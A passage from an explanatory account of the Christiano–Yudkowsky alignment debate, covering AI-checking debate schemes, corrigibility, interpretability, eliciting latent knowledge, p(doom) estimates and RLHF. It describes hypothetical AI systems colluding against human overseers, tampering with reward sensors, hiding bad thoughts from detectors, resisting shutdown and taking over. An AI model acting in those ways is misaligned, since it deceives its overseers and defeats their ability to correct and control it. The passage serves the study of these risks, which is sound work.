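Christiano's hopes depended heavily on AI becoming useful before it became lethal. He expected early systems to make small contributions at first by suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing repairs. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He accepted that this does not remove the problem, because AI might also fail where humans had failed. But it weakens the argument that AI self-improvement would quickly outpace alignment research, since AI would be accelerating both.

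AI research and alignment work may not speed up equally, however. The critic argued that developers can often write down exactly what they want from AI research and so produce plenty of training data for it. A faster program or a higher test score is easy to recognise, but progress on alignment is much harder to define.

Yudkowsky's objection went further, because he thought people could not check the most important work an AI gave them. In his view, a powerful system considers options its operators never think of, and its actions pass through a complicated world before they have their full effects. People could understand all the consequences of an AI's plan in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. He compared the situation to giving the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold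 air comes out, because they would not know the physics.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answered that this does not fit practical experience of research, because checking a result is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field. A mathematician can follow a proof they could never have found, and an engineer can test a machine somebody else designed. Even the critic agreed that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge that checking is easier, but did not accept that any existing scheme for checking AI's work was foolproof.

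Alignment may still be one of the fields where work is harder to check. Christiano had just agreed that many projects meant to help with alignment made no progress on the key difficulties, and the people running them presumably disagreed. If human researchers can't settle whether one another's work is useful, they will have similar trouble with work produced by AI, and there will be much more of it to read. An AI might also try to pass a test for reasons of its own, which engineers don't usually have to worry about when they test a machine.

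AI systems might help with the checking. In a debate, for instance, one system proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate against the humans. In his example, one system designs dangerous machinery and offers the checking system half the universe to stay silent. Christiano replied that schemes like debate needn't appeal to what the systems want, because developers can keep training until they find a system that raises convincing objections to other systems' proposals. The critic answered that a system might compete properly almost every time and then behave differently at one crucial moment. Further training could correct it afterwards, but that would be too late if it had already persuaded someone to release a dangerous AI.

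A debate also fails if AI can talk people into anything. Yudkowsky expected systems strong enough for a pivotal act to be very good at manipulation. Christiano saw no reason why AI must become superhuman at persuasion before research. Developers would train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together, whereas a system trying to win a debate would often work alone. He also very weakly expected research to be AI's natural strength, because humans did not evolve to do it and so are easier to beat at it.

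Christiano had written that AI might make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. He soon withdrew the claim after a commenter objected that this was a very high bar. He still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with people's, but he now expected people to have plenty to add because they and AI would be good at different things.

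The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research fits Christiano's expectation that AI would become useful to researchers early. But Anthropic's figure covers all of its AI research, so it doesn't show whether alignment work is keeping pace with the rest.

### How much anyone knew about the difficulty

Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from long experience of failure. One of his examples was corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. He argued that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, since being switched off makes the goal harder to achieve. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, and Yudkowsky described the approach as unworkable.

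Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula was very little evidence about whether one existed or was needed. MIRI was small, and few people had ever worked on alignment. He added that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was. It might be very hard, and people might fail even if it was easy.

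He also thought that Yudkowsky moved too quickly from arguing that one version of a research programme fails to concluding that nothing like it can work. A programme is hopeless only if every version of it fails, including versions that future researchers will think of after years of learning. A critic should at least deal with the strongest existing version, and Christiano said Yudkowsky had not. He thought Yudkowsky was much more ready to believe that a future AI would find some way to cause trouble than that future humans would find some way to prevent it.

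Christiano's main example was interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. Yudkowsky argued that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large models, and that knowing might not help much. In his argument, developers who discovered that a system of medium strength was planning to kill them still wouldn't know how to build a strong system without such plans. If they trained the system until their detector found no more bad thoughts, they would be teaching it partly to have better thoughts and partly to have bad ones that are harder to detect.

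Christiano agreed that the problem was hard and that many people were too optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky knew little about the current state of the field and was relying on general intuition. He wrote that he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had claimed moderate confidence. His reply does not answer Yudkowsky's point about detectors, which is an argument and not just an intuition. That point is a reason to be careful about training against a detector, but developers could still use one to decide whether a finished system is safe to release.

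Yudkowsky had said that nobody else could have written his list, and took this as a bad sign for the field. Christiano answered that an ARC report already described at least ten equally serious difficulties, about half of them also on Yudkowsky's list. The report is about "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. If developers reward a system for what a camera shows, it can earn the reward by tampering with the camera, much as the robot hand did in 2017. A more advanced system might tamper in ways that people could not recognise even after studying its plan for a very long time.

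The report describes another difficulty, which appears even if people never make a mistake during training. The developers want the system to report what is true, but a system that understands the world already has a good model of how humans judge things, and can easily reuse it to predict what a human *would say*. The two kinds of answer differ only on questions where humans would be wrong, which are the questions people most need the AI to answer.

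Yudkowsky, in what appears to be his reply, said he had skimmed the report and found no single list of its difficulties. He thought it generally useful to collect problems in one place, and admitted he had not done enough of this himself. Christiano pointed him to the footnote where he had now listed ten. The exchange supports Christiano's claim that other people were finding serious problems independently. It is less reassuring about the chance of success, because Christiano, though more hopeful, was adding to the list of obstacles.

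Christiano believed there were more paths to success than Yudkowsky suggested in his list. In his own research he assumed that almost everything would go wrong, but he thought much of the chance of survival came from easier cases, such as those where copying human reasoning is good enough or people can check what AI produces. He also noted that people are certainly trying to solve alignment, while there will be AI systems trying to cause trouble only if people have already failed at a large part of it.

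The critic replied that if engineers overlook something important in a rocket's design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out more efficient than planned. The critic argued that a good future is also a narrow target, so ignorance about AI should make people more worried. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds uncertainty reassuring, but it doesn't justify near certainty of disaster, because rocket engineers test their designs and Christiano argued that alignment researchers could too.

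### Evolution and animal breeding

Yudkowsky repeated MIRI's argument from evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but left them wanting many other things. He stressed that humans served evolution's "goal" fairly well for tens of thousands of years. They stopped during a burst of technological progress that included contraception, when their abilities had outgrown the conditions that shaped them.

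Christiano regarded natural selection as a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was steering it, whereas AI developers choose what to reward, look at the results and change the training. He again preferred the comparison with animal breeding, and extended it. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans then ran the breeding programme carefully at each stage, he thought it might plausibly keep working until far beyond current human abilities.

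Nobody has run this experiment, and readers disagreed about what it would show. One who agreed with most of the essay was quite unsure how the breeding would turn out. The critic thought people might learn to fake the traits breeders measured. The critic also noted that breeders would start with an advantage, since friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI does not. Breeders also understand their animals fairly well, while AI developers can steer training in principle but have no good theory of how changing it alters a system's goals.

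Another commenter used human beings as evidence *for* optimism. Yudkowsky had claimed that nobody knows how to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs or rewards. The commenter replied that people reliably come to care about other people, dogs and good food, and still care about their families after learning that everything is made of atoms, so the genome must somehow produce this with fairly crude reward signals.

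The reply to this commenter was that humans show a learning process can produce minds that care about real things, and can even do so predictably. But nobody chose those things in advance and then succeeded in making humans care about them, as AI developers have to do with their systems. The commenter accepted that developers would need a process they could steer. Breeding supports Christiano's case better than evolution does because breeders steer the process, although they have never worked on an animal that understood what they were doing.

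### Imitating human thought

Developers might make AI safer by training it to think the way people do. Yudkowsky considered this hard and probably impossible because, he argued, words record only the surface of human thought and no dataset contains the rest. He also expected an AI's thoughts to be utterly alien, built from concepts that would not translate into human ones.

Christiano found this plausible but far from obvious. He thought five years of progress in language models was significant evidence against it, and he put the chance that imitation could compete with other methods when AI became transformative at about 50-50. He thought a system might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, even if their words convey their thoughts poorly, and that much of its scientific knowledge might come from recognisable experiments and arguments. He also noted that AI would be fast and cheap,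 so it could change the world while understanding many things less well than people do.

In the next exchange in the comments, the other commenter, apparently Yudkowsky again, conceded to Christiano that imitation can produce a powerful system. But he argued that in the limit, the result would be a system with its own goals that works out how to imitate people. An actor who plays a surgeon convincingly in every possible scene would need to know surgery, but might want something quite different from what the surgeon wants.

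Christiano did not deny that this could happen, but asked whether it would happen before or after AI became superhuman. In the language models of 2022, imitation seemed to come first, since it was much easier to get them to plan by having them copy people who plan than by giving them a task that required planning of their own. He suggested that each stronger model of this kind should count as weak evidence that the change comes late, and invited predictions of when it would come.

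The critic objected that training a language model to predict the next word wastes resources. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "colour" and "color" a probability of one half each incurs a penalty of about 0.69, the same as if it gave those probabilities to "yes" and "no" on a medical question. The model must therefore use resources to copy habits that no user cares about, and a system trained only to get the right answer could do the job with fewer.

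Developers can avoid this waste by starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning, as they already commonly do. But the finished system is then no longer just a copy of human thinking, and it may lose whatever safety came from the copying. Christiano allowed for this in his essay, where he listed many techniques between copying each step of human reasoning and rewarding only the final result. A system's safety would depend on where it falls between the two.

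The language model that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 wrote its proofs in ordinary language. This fits Christiano's expectation that strong AI could do its scientific work in a form people recognise. It is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because an alien process could still find a proof that can be translated into human terms.

### The verdict on Yudkowsky's reasoning

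In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano judged overall that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations, backed by fairly clear arguments, but made claims much stronger than those arguments supported. He thought that in most of his list, Yudkowsky drew controversial conclusions from facts nobody disputed, and that someone arguing this way should set out each step so that others can examine it. He believed that anyone who pressed Yudkowsky on the key points would soon reach details Yudkowsky could not defend to a clever and disinterested audience. He also doubted that Yudkowsky could state his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them.

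Yudkowsky relied on intuitions that he thought experience had confirmed. Christiano replied that good intuitions about the world ought to produce better predictions than other people make, and renewed his offer to compete on any question Yudkowsky chose. He mentioned two of Yudkowsky's past predictions that had gone badly. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists were wrong to believe the Higgs boson existed, but they later found it. He had also thought that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

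Intuition can also come from long practice with arguments, as a mathematician's does. But experienced mathematicians who disagree about a theorem settle it with a proof, and Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to do the equivalent. In 2025 Yudkowsky won their one formal bet. That counts in his favour, though the bet covered a single question about mathematics, and AI was already a large industry when the winning system arrived.

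Many readers who knew the field agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky was overconfident. One, who had debated Yudkowsky, said that Yudkowsky had often remarked that he found his ideas hard to explain. This reader suspected that Yudkowsky would find it easier if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Another reader had made a similar list of disagreements but kept it private. Yudkowsky asked why, and said that people who thought they had solutions should speak up.

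The critic shared Christiano's complaint about overconfidence but thought he had missed a more important point, that companies were rushing ahead with a technology they barely understood and whose effects their own leaders expected to be unprecedented. Christiano had written that surviving worlds probably don't have a plan of the kind Yudkowsky was looking for. The critic granted that this might be true but argued that the sane response to so much uncertainty was to stop making AI more capable until people had thought for a long time. The critic believed there was still plenty to learn from theory and from experiments on existing methods.

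Yudkowsky answered this critic too, mainly to correct the claim that he expected to solve alignment on paper. He thought neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough, even together. He wanted humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before trying again. Someone objected that a person who fears minds too complicated to analyse should also fear humans with an IQ above 300. The answer was that humans already care about other humans to some degree, so a modestly improved human brain starts from a much better place than a machine does.

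## His probabilities of catastrophe, April 2023

In early 2023, people who worried about AI often summed up their views in a single number, the probability of doom or "p(doom)". Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) collected several of these estimates in March. They ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Christiano's was 10 to 20%, below the average of about 30% among people working on alignment. These figures may not all measure the same thing. For instance, the 10% or 20% that Christiano had given Filan was an expected loss, not the probability of any particular event.

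### Two numbers from one podcast

The confusion grew in April, when Christiano appeared on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. In the first ten minutes of *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, the hosts, Adams and Hoffman (2023), asked him how likely death by AI was. He gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and about "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) quoted both figures.

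The first figure is the probability of one kind of disaster, and the second is the overall probability of things going badly wrong. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he gave the second after the hosts raised Yudkowsky's scenario. He said his own view was a little less extreme and described a more gradual acceleration.

Reports of the interview blurred the two figures. TechRadar's headline gave a 50% chance of doom and called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators, although he had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the lower range. Even the podcast's own announcement, Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, changed the meaning of the 10 to 20% to the chance of misalignment leading to "a catastrophic outcome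 for the human race", which could include disasters that kill nobody.

Christiano responded later that month with a short post, *My views on "doom"*, which gives a separate probability for each version of the question. He said in the comments that he wrote it largely to avoid confusion, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

### The figures

In the post, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Two of the three main probabilities cover the ten years after someone builds it.

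| Outcome | Part | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | | 22% |
| | AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| | Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows some day | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | | 20% |
| | They die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| | They die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
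| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | | 46% |
| | AI takeover, as above | 22% |
| | Most humans die for other reasons, as above | 9% |
| | Some other failure during a period of very fast technological change | 15% |

The 22% and the 20% overlap, because 11 points of the 20% are also takeovers. To avoid counting those twice, the 46% includes only the other 9 points of the 20%. The 15% for systems that humans build covers anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. The 7% is for a later stage, when AI systems design their successors.

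The figures also match the podcast remarks. The 11% probability of mass death through takeover falls within the 10 to 20% range, and the 46% is close to 50-50. The numbers in the headlines were real, but they were probabilities of different events.

If every takeover happens within the ten years, 100 possible futures divide up as follows:

- In 11, AI takes over and most people die within ten years.
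- In 11, AI takes over and most people are still alive after ten years.
- In 9, AI doesn't take over but most people die anyway.
- In 15, most people live and AI doesn't take over, but the future is ruined in some other way.
- In 54, none of this happens.

So in 26 of the 46 bad futures, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. Reading "doom" as death would greatly overstate how likely Christiano thought death was, while his 20% figure for death covers less than half of the total danger he estimated.

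By "most humans" he meant more than half, and he said the 20% was fairly close to his estimate of the average share of humanity killed, or about 1.6 billion of eight billion people. He also labelled the 9% "additional extinction probability" in one place, although a war could kill 60% of people without causing extinction. When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise and had assumed that the probabilities of extinction and of most humans dying were very similar.

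### Takeover without mass death, and ruin without takeover

Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone. One reader guessed that people might survive because the transition was slow enough for them to remain useful, or because developers had partly succeeded at alignment. Christiano answered that survival depended mainly on whether AI systems cared about humans *a little*. That might be enough because keeping eight billion people alive would take very little of the resources of a civilisation far richer than ours.

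He found several sources of such concern plausible. AI systems might pick up ordinary morality, or have complicated, messy values that leave some room for people. He also mentioned two stranger possibilities from decision theory. In "acausal trade", an AI helps distant agents it can never contact because it predicts they will help it in return. In "evidential cooperation in large worlds", an AI treats its own kindness as evidence that similar minds elsewhere are being kind too, which gives it a reason to be kind.

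This is a partial answer to MIRI's argument for extinction, which assumes that AI systems would be completely indifferent to humans. But Christiano did not claim to know how likely they were to care a little. He said he hadn't thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI systems that care little about humans already seemed bad for humans in expectation. He agreed that it matters whether the chance of everybody dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but said it made little difference to what he worked on.

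Some people who are much more worried about takeover than Christiano is make the same distinction. In a later online discussion, one participant was 95% convinced that takeover would almost certainly follow if someone built superintelligence soon, but gave only a 10 to 30% chance that everyone would die as a result. The participant assigned most of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment, in which people survive with a trivial share of what humanity could have had.

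The last 15 percentage points of the 46% cover futures in which people keep control of AI but still ruin their future. Christiano's examples were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. One commenter was surprised that he considered this about as likely as takeover, and suggested that working on it might be a neglected way to reduce risk. Someone replied that it would be harder to influence because it would come later, when people could already use an enormous amount of superhuman AI work.

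Another reader objected to dividing the future into good and irreversibly bad. If AI helped one immortal dictator take all political power, the future would plainly not be good, but whether it was permanently bad would depend on the dictator's psychology, which might change over a thousand years. Christiano's figures have no category for a terrible but temporary future. They also don't distinguish between permanently bad futures, and readers asked him without success how he would divide his probability between a police state and something much crueller.

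### What follows from the figures, and a mismatch

In Christiano's estimates, the first AI systems avoid taking over in 85% of cases, and later systems take over in 7% of all cases. If the first systems don't take over, the chance that later ones will is therefore 7/85, or about 8%. Christiano evidently thought that the first stage, when humans are still building AI themselves, is the more dangerous one.

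Christiano's figures imply at least a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over. This minimum comes from dividing 11%, his probability that a takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI, by 22%, his probability of a takeover at any time. A popular spreadsheet of the figures encouraged readers to treat 50% as the answer, but a commenter noticed that the 11% leaves out later deaths. If there is a further 3% chance that a takeover kills most people after the ten years, the answer is 14/22, or about 64%.

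Christiano had told another reader that almost all his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the two cases. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, because AI systems could take over in the eighth year and leave people alive until the fifteenth.

Christiano thought doom nearly four times as likely as Vitalik Buterin did, but he was far less sure that it would mean extinction. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. His numbers imply at least a 75% chance that everyone is dead by 2050 if AI causes doom at all. A commenter compared this with Christiano's numbers, dividing his 20% chance that most people die by his 46% chance of doom to get a 43% chance that most people die if doom occurs. The commenter guessed that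 "most" would mean "all" in under 70% of those cases, which brings the chance of extinction down to 30%, and lower still by 2050 because powerful AI might not arrive until the 2040s.

### When powerful AI might arrive

The post contains no dates, but Christiano gave some six months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and collects its energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

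He called this a slightly odd way to define the milestone, since building anything so large depends on a civilisation's industry as well as its intelligence. He took it to mean capturing roughly a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is about half of the Sun's output. This milestone is much harder to reach than AI that can do most jobs, but Christiano thought the gap between the two might be only a couple of years. Reaching it by 2030 would therefore probably require AI that could do human jobs about three or four years after the interview.

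To explain why he gave only 15%, he imagined a model trained with about 100,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He thought there was about a 50% chance that such a model would still be weaker than people in important ways. Even if it was clever enough, he gave a 50% chance that companies would have to do a great deal of tedious work, such as gathering data and changing how people worked, before it could take over their jobs. That left 25%, which he lowered to 15% to allow for deliberate slowdowns and for society being bad at using new technology.

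Patel asked Christiano why he was less confident than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that larger models would soon match people. Christiano agreed that larger models would be smarter, and said it would be really weird if they weren't. But he saw no trend that showed how smart they had to be to match people. Researchers could predict how well a larger model would guess the next word, but nobody could convert that into an estimate of how much useful research it would do. So he spread his probability more evenly over the coming years, including a real chance of something drastic within the next year.

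He said that all of the figures were "pretty made up", that he hadn't revisited them for six to nine months, and that the 40% probably dated from before GPT-4 or even ChatGPT. During the interview he noticed that his guesses about the larger model would suggest something like 60% by 2040, and he said he had no idea which number he would endorse after thinking about it. The 15% and 40% may have been even older than he remembered. In June 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, he had given the same percentages for the same two years as the chance of a "singularity".

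Combining the timelines with the earlier post gives only a rough estimate. If the chance of irreversible damage is 46% no matter when powerful AI arrives, there is about an 18% chance (40% of 46%) that AI reaches the Dyson sphere milestone by 2040 and ruins the future. This probably understates the danger, because AI would make human labour obsolete before reaching that milestone, and because Christiano had said in 2019 that the risk would be higher if advanced AI came soon.

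### Whether such numbers mean anything

Christiano gave a similar warning about the post's figures, saying they were best guesses meant to communicate his beliefs and did not come from a calibrated model. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". At that precision, the difference between the 9% and the 11% is meaningless, and the fact that the parts add up exactly shows only that his arithmetic was correct.

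He also told people not to defer to his estimates, even the 15% for systems that humans build, which was the only one that had much to do with his job. On everything else he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". A reader suggested that he report his average and usual range instead of one day's guess, which would have been more informative.

One commenter reached a similar probability of AI takeover by a different method, first setting aside 33% for outcomes outside the usual categories, then giving AI misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad in the remainder. That left about 60%, which the commenter split by whether people solve alignment before AI becomes able to take over the world (60% of cases) or afterwards (40%). This gave a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of doom, compared with Christiano's 22% and 46%. The commenter took little comfort from the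 similar takeover figures and thought they mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this field.

Christiano replied that he could state the substance of his view without numbers. He thought takeover was a real possibility, not an exotic scenario. He said that by the time people build powerful AI, the world will probably be changing fast enough for a great deal to happen in ten years. He also considered the world reasonably robust against extinction but much less so against takeover and other failures, because nothing outside the process corrects them. He thought his probabilities added little beyond quantifying that stance, and the commenter agreed with all of it.

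Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much broader objection in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Insurers use past cases, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a deadly asteroid impact from physics and from thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

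Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of predicting ordinary events, which often leads people to trust a forecaster's judgement, is weak evidence about how well the forecaster can predict a unique event, and that someone with such a record can still make large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores that the first was better.

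That example is weaker against Christiano than against someone who puts the risk at 1%. A forecaster who regularly said 46% about things that almost never happened would soon score badly. But Christiano can't be tested this way either, since there is only one arrival of powerful AI to forecast. The post also gives almost no argument for its individual numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind theirs.

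Their best evidence that judgement is unreliable comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Christiano's figures are far higher, though his 20% is for most people dying and his 46% includes futures in which nobody dies. Others who considered takeover directly also gave much lower figures than his. One later writer put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%.

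Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are biased upwards. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can show commitment to AI safety. This bias may well exist in Christiano's field, although he was less pessimistic than many of his colleagues.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, on the basis of a number nobody can justify. They don't object to forecasts as research or as a help to private decisions. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently claim, as they do, that restricting AI development would probably make it worse. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions, but a government that accepts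 this principle still has to decide what to do about a danger that nobody can rule out.

Christiano's view of the evidence was closer to Englander's. He had equally little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk would be real and hard to fix and people who were confident that it wouldn't. A probability of 22% can obscure this, because it doesn't show whether the person giving it knows a lot or very little about an uncertain event.

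Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to separate the two. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

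An expert's view then consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The ordinary probability is C / (C + N). A 22% chance of takeover could come from C = 0.22 and N = 0.78, with no ignorance, or from C = 0.022 and N = 0.078, with 0.9 left for ignorance. Takeover has a plausibility of 0.22 in the first case and 0.922 in the second, and a government might reasonably respond to them very differently. Christiano's comments suggest something nearer the second case, although he never gave such figures. Lohn admits that these numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, so they show how much an expert doesn't know but don't reduce it.

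### If nobody tried to prevent a takeover

Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a forecast of disaster is useful for policy only if it is clear what people are assumed to do about it. For climate change, forecasters can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But there is no clear picture of AI without any safety effort, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. This problem applies directly to Christiano's figures.

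Christiano's 22% probability of AI takeover assumed realistic efforts to prevent it. In the comments on his post, he first said that the probability might be 50% without any policy effort, then decided that 50% was closer to his estimate for the AI systems humans build, which he had put at 15% with such efforts. On these figures, efforts to prevent takeover reduce the risk from those systems by about 70%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80 to 90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He added that a great deal depended on what "no effort" meant, and that the idea didn't seem fully coherent.

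The 50% still shows how he differed from more pessimistic readers. One of them put the chance of disaster without an effective response at 95% or more, because building transformative AI looked somewhat easier than aligning it. Christiano thought the disagreement was real, and said that someone confident the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. But the 50% and the 95% measured different things. The reader later explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people tried had been insufficient, which makes disaster nearly certain by definition, since only luck could then prevent it.

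Christiano's 50% estimate allowed for the possibility that the problem was fairly easy, and that companies might solve it because they wanted a good product or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. A reader objected that careful companies couldn't stop careless ones without new laws or a single decisive "pivotal act". Christiano replied that it was unclear whether a mixture of careful and careless developers leads to takeover. He assumed that developers would sell AI systems to police forces and armies, which would use them to enforce existing laws and win wars against rivals who also had AI. This is his old argument against a pivotal act, and its obvious weakness is that in the failure he had described in 2019, AI systems gain power because people put them in charge of things like armies.

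Another reader put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80 to 90% and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After learning that it was 46%, the reader concluded that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed.

Someone also asked how much more pessimistic Christiano would become if every alignment researcher quit the next day to play professional tennis. He answered that his predictions depended little on the alignment research then under way and more on how hard the problem would turn out to be: whether AI systems would learn to deceive their makers, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, and how much intellectual work AI would do before it was able to take over.

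## Whether safety work that helps AI companies lowers the risk, 2022 to 2023

Some people in AI safety thought one part of alignment research had already done more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and the profits paid for more powerful systems. Christiano had pointed out this danger himself in 2021, and between December 2022 and July 2023 he wrote three essays that are relevant to it.

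### Alignment and inoffensive chatbots

Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies were using alignment techniques to stop chatbots from saying offensive things or helping people break the law. He welcomed this as a way to test the techniques on real systems. He was especially interested in training AI to be honest, which he expected to get harder once people could no longer check its claims. But he worried that companies would produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive" systems, and that people who found them annoying would turn against alignment itself.

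Christiano distinguished the ability to control how an AI system behaves from decisions about how it should behave. In the comments, he said that people could dislike a company's decisions and still want customers, developers and regulators to be able to decide how AI behaves, rather than leave it to accidents of training. He added that nobody should object to using alignment for "not murdering everyone". One commenter thought the backlash was already happening.

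Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agreed with the warning about a backlash. But in his reply, *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, he disagreed that work on preventing extinction could be kept separate from present uses of AI.

### Why he had worked on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, Christiano defended his early work. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it on people's judgements of the likely consequences of its actions, perhaps with help from AI assistants. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to seize control, then do so too quickly for anyone to correct it.

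He wanted other researchers to work on those deeper problems. But before 2017, most of the people he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He set out to show that it worked. His manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use real human judgements straight away instead of simulated ones. Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype in which AI helped people with harder tasks by the end of that year. Both took about 2.5 times as long as he had hoped.

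He gave several reasons for thinking the work had been worth doing. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use the same ingredients. Researchers also learn how to make ideas work in practice, and he feared that an alignment field that avoided anything useful to companies might do no engineering.

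Christiano wrote that people should reject a "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on AI safety, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He also accepted that most of the benefits he had listed would disappear if learning from human judgements could never work, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it couldn't. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that systems would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures, but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

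### How much it sped up AI

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He later added a footnote with a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

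Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. He was baffled that Christiano called RLHF unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

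Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3 without the public noticing, and that ChatGPT gave people an easy way to find out. He expected that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would have discovered how good the models were no later than GPT-4's release. He also complained that if people credited every such event with such a large effect, the total would far exceed the whole variation in AI investment.

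Part of the disagreement turned out to be about what they were counting. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. They still drew different conclusions from it:
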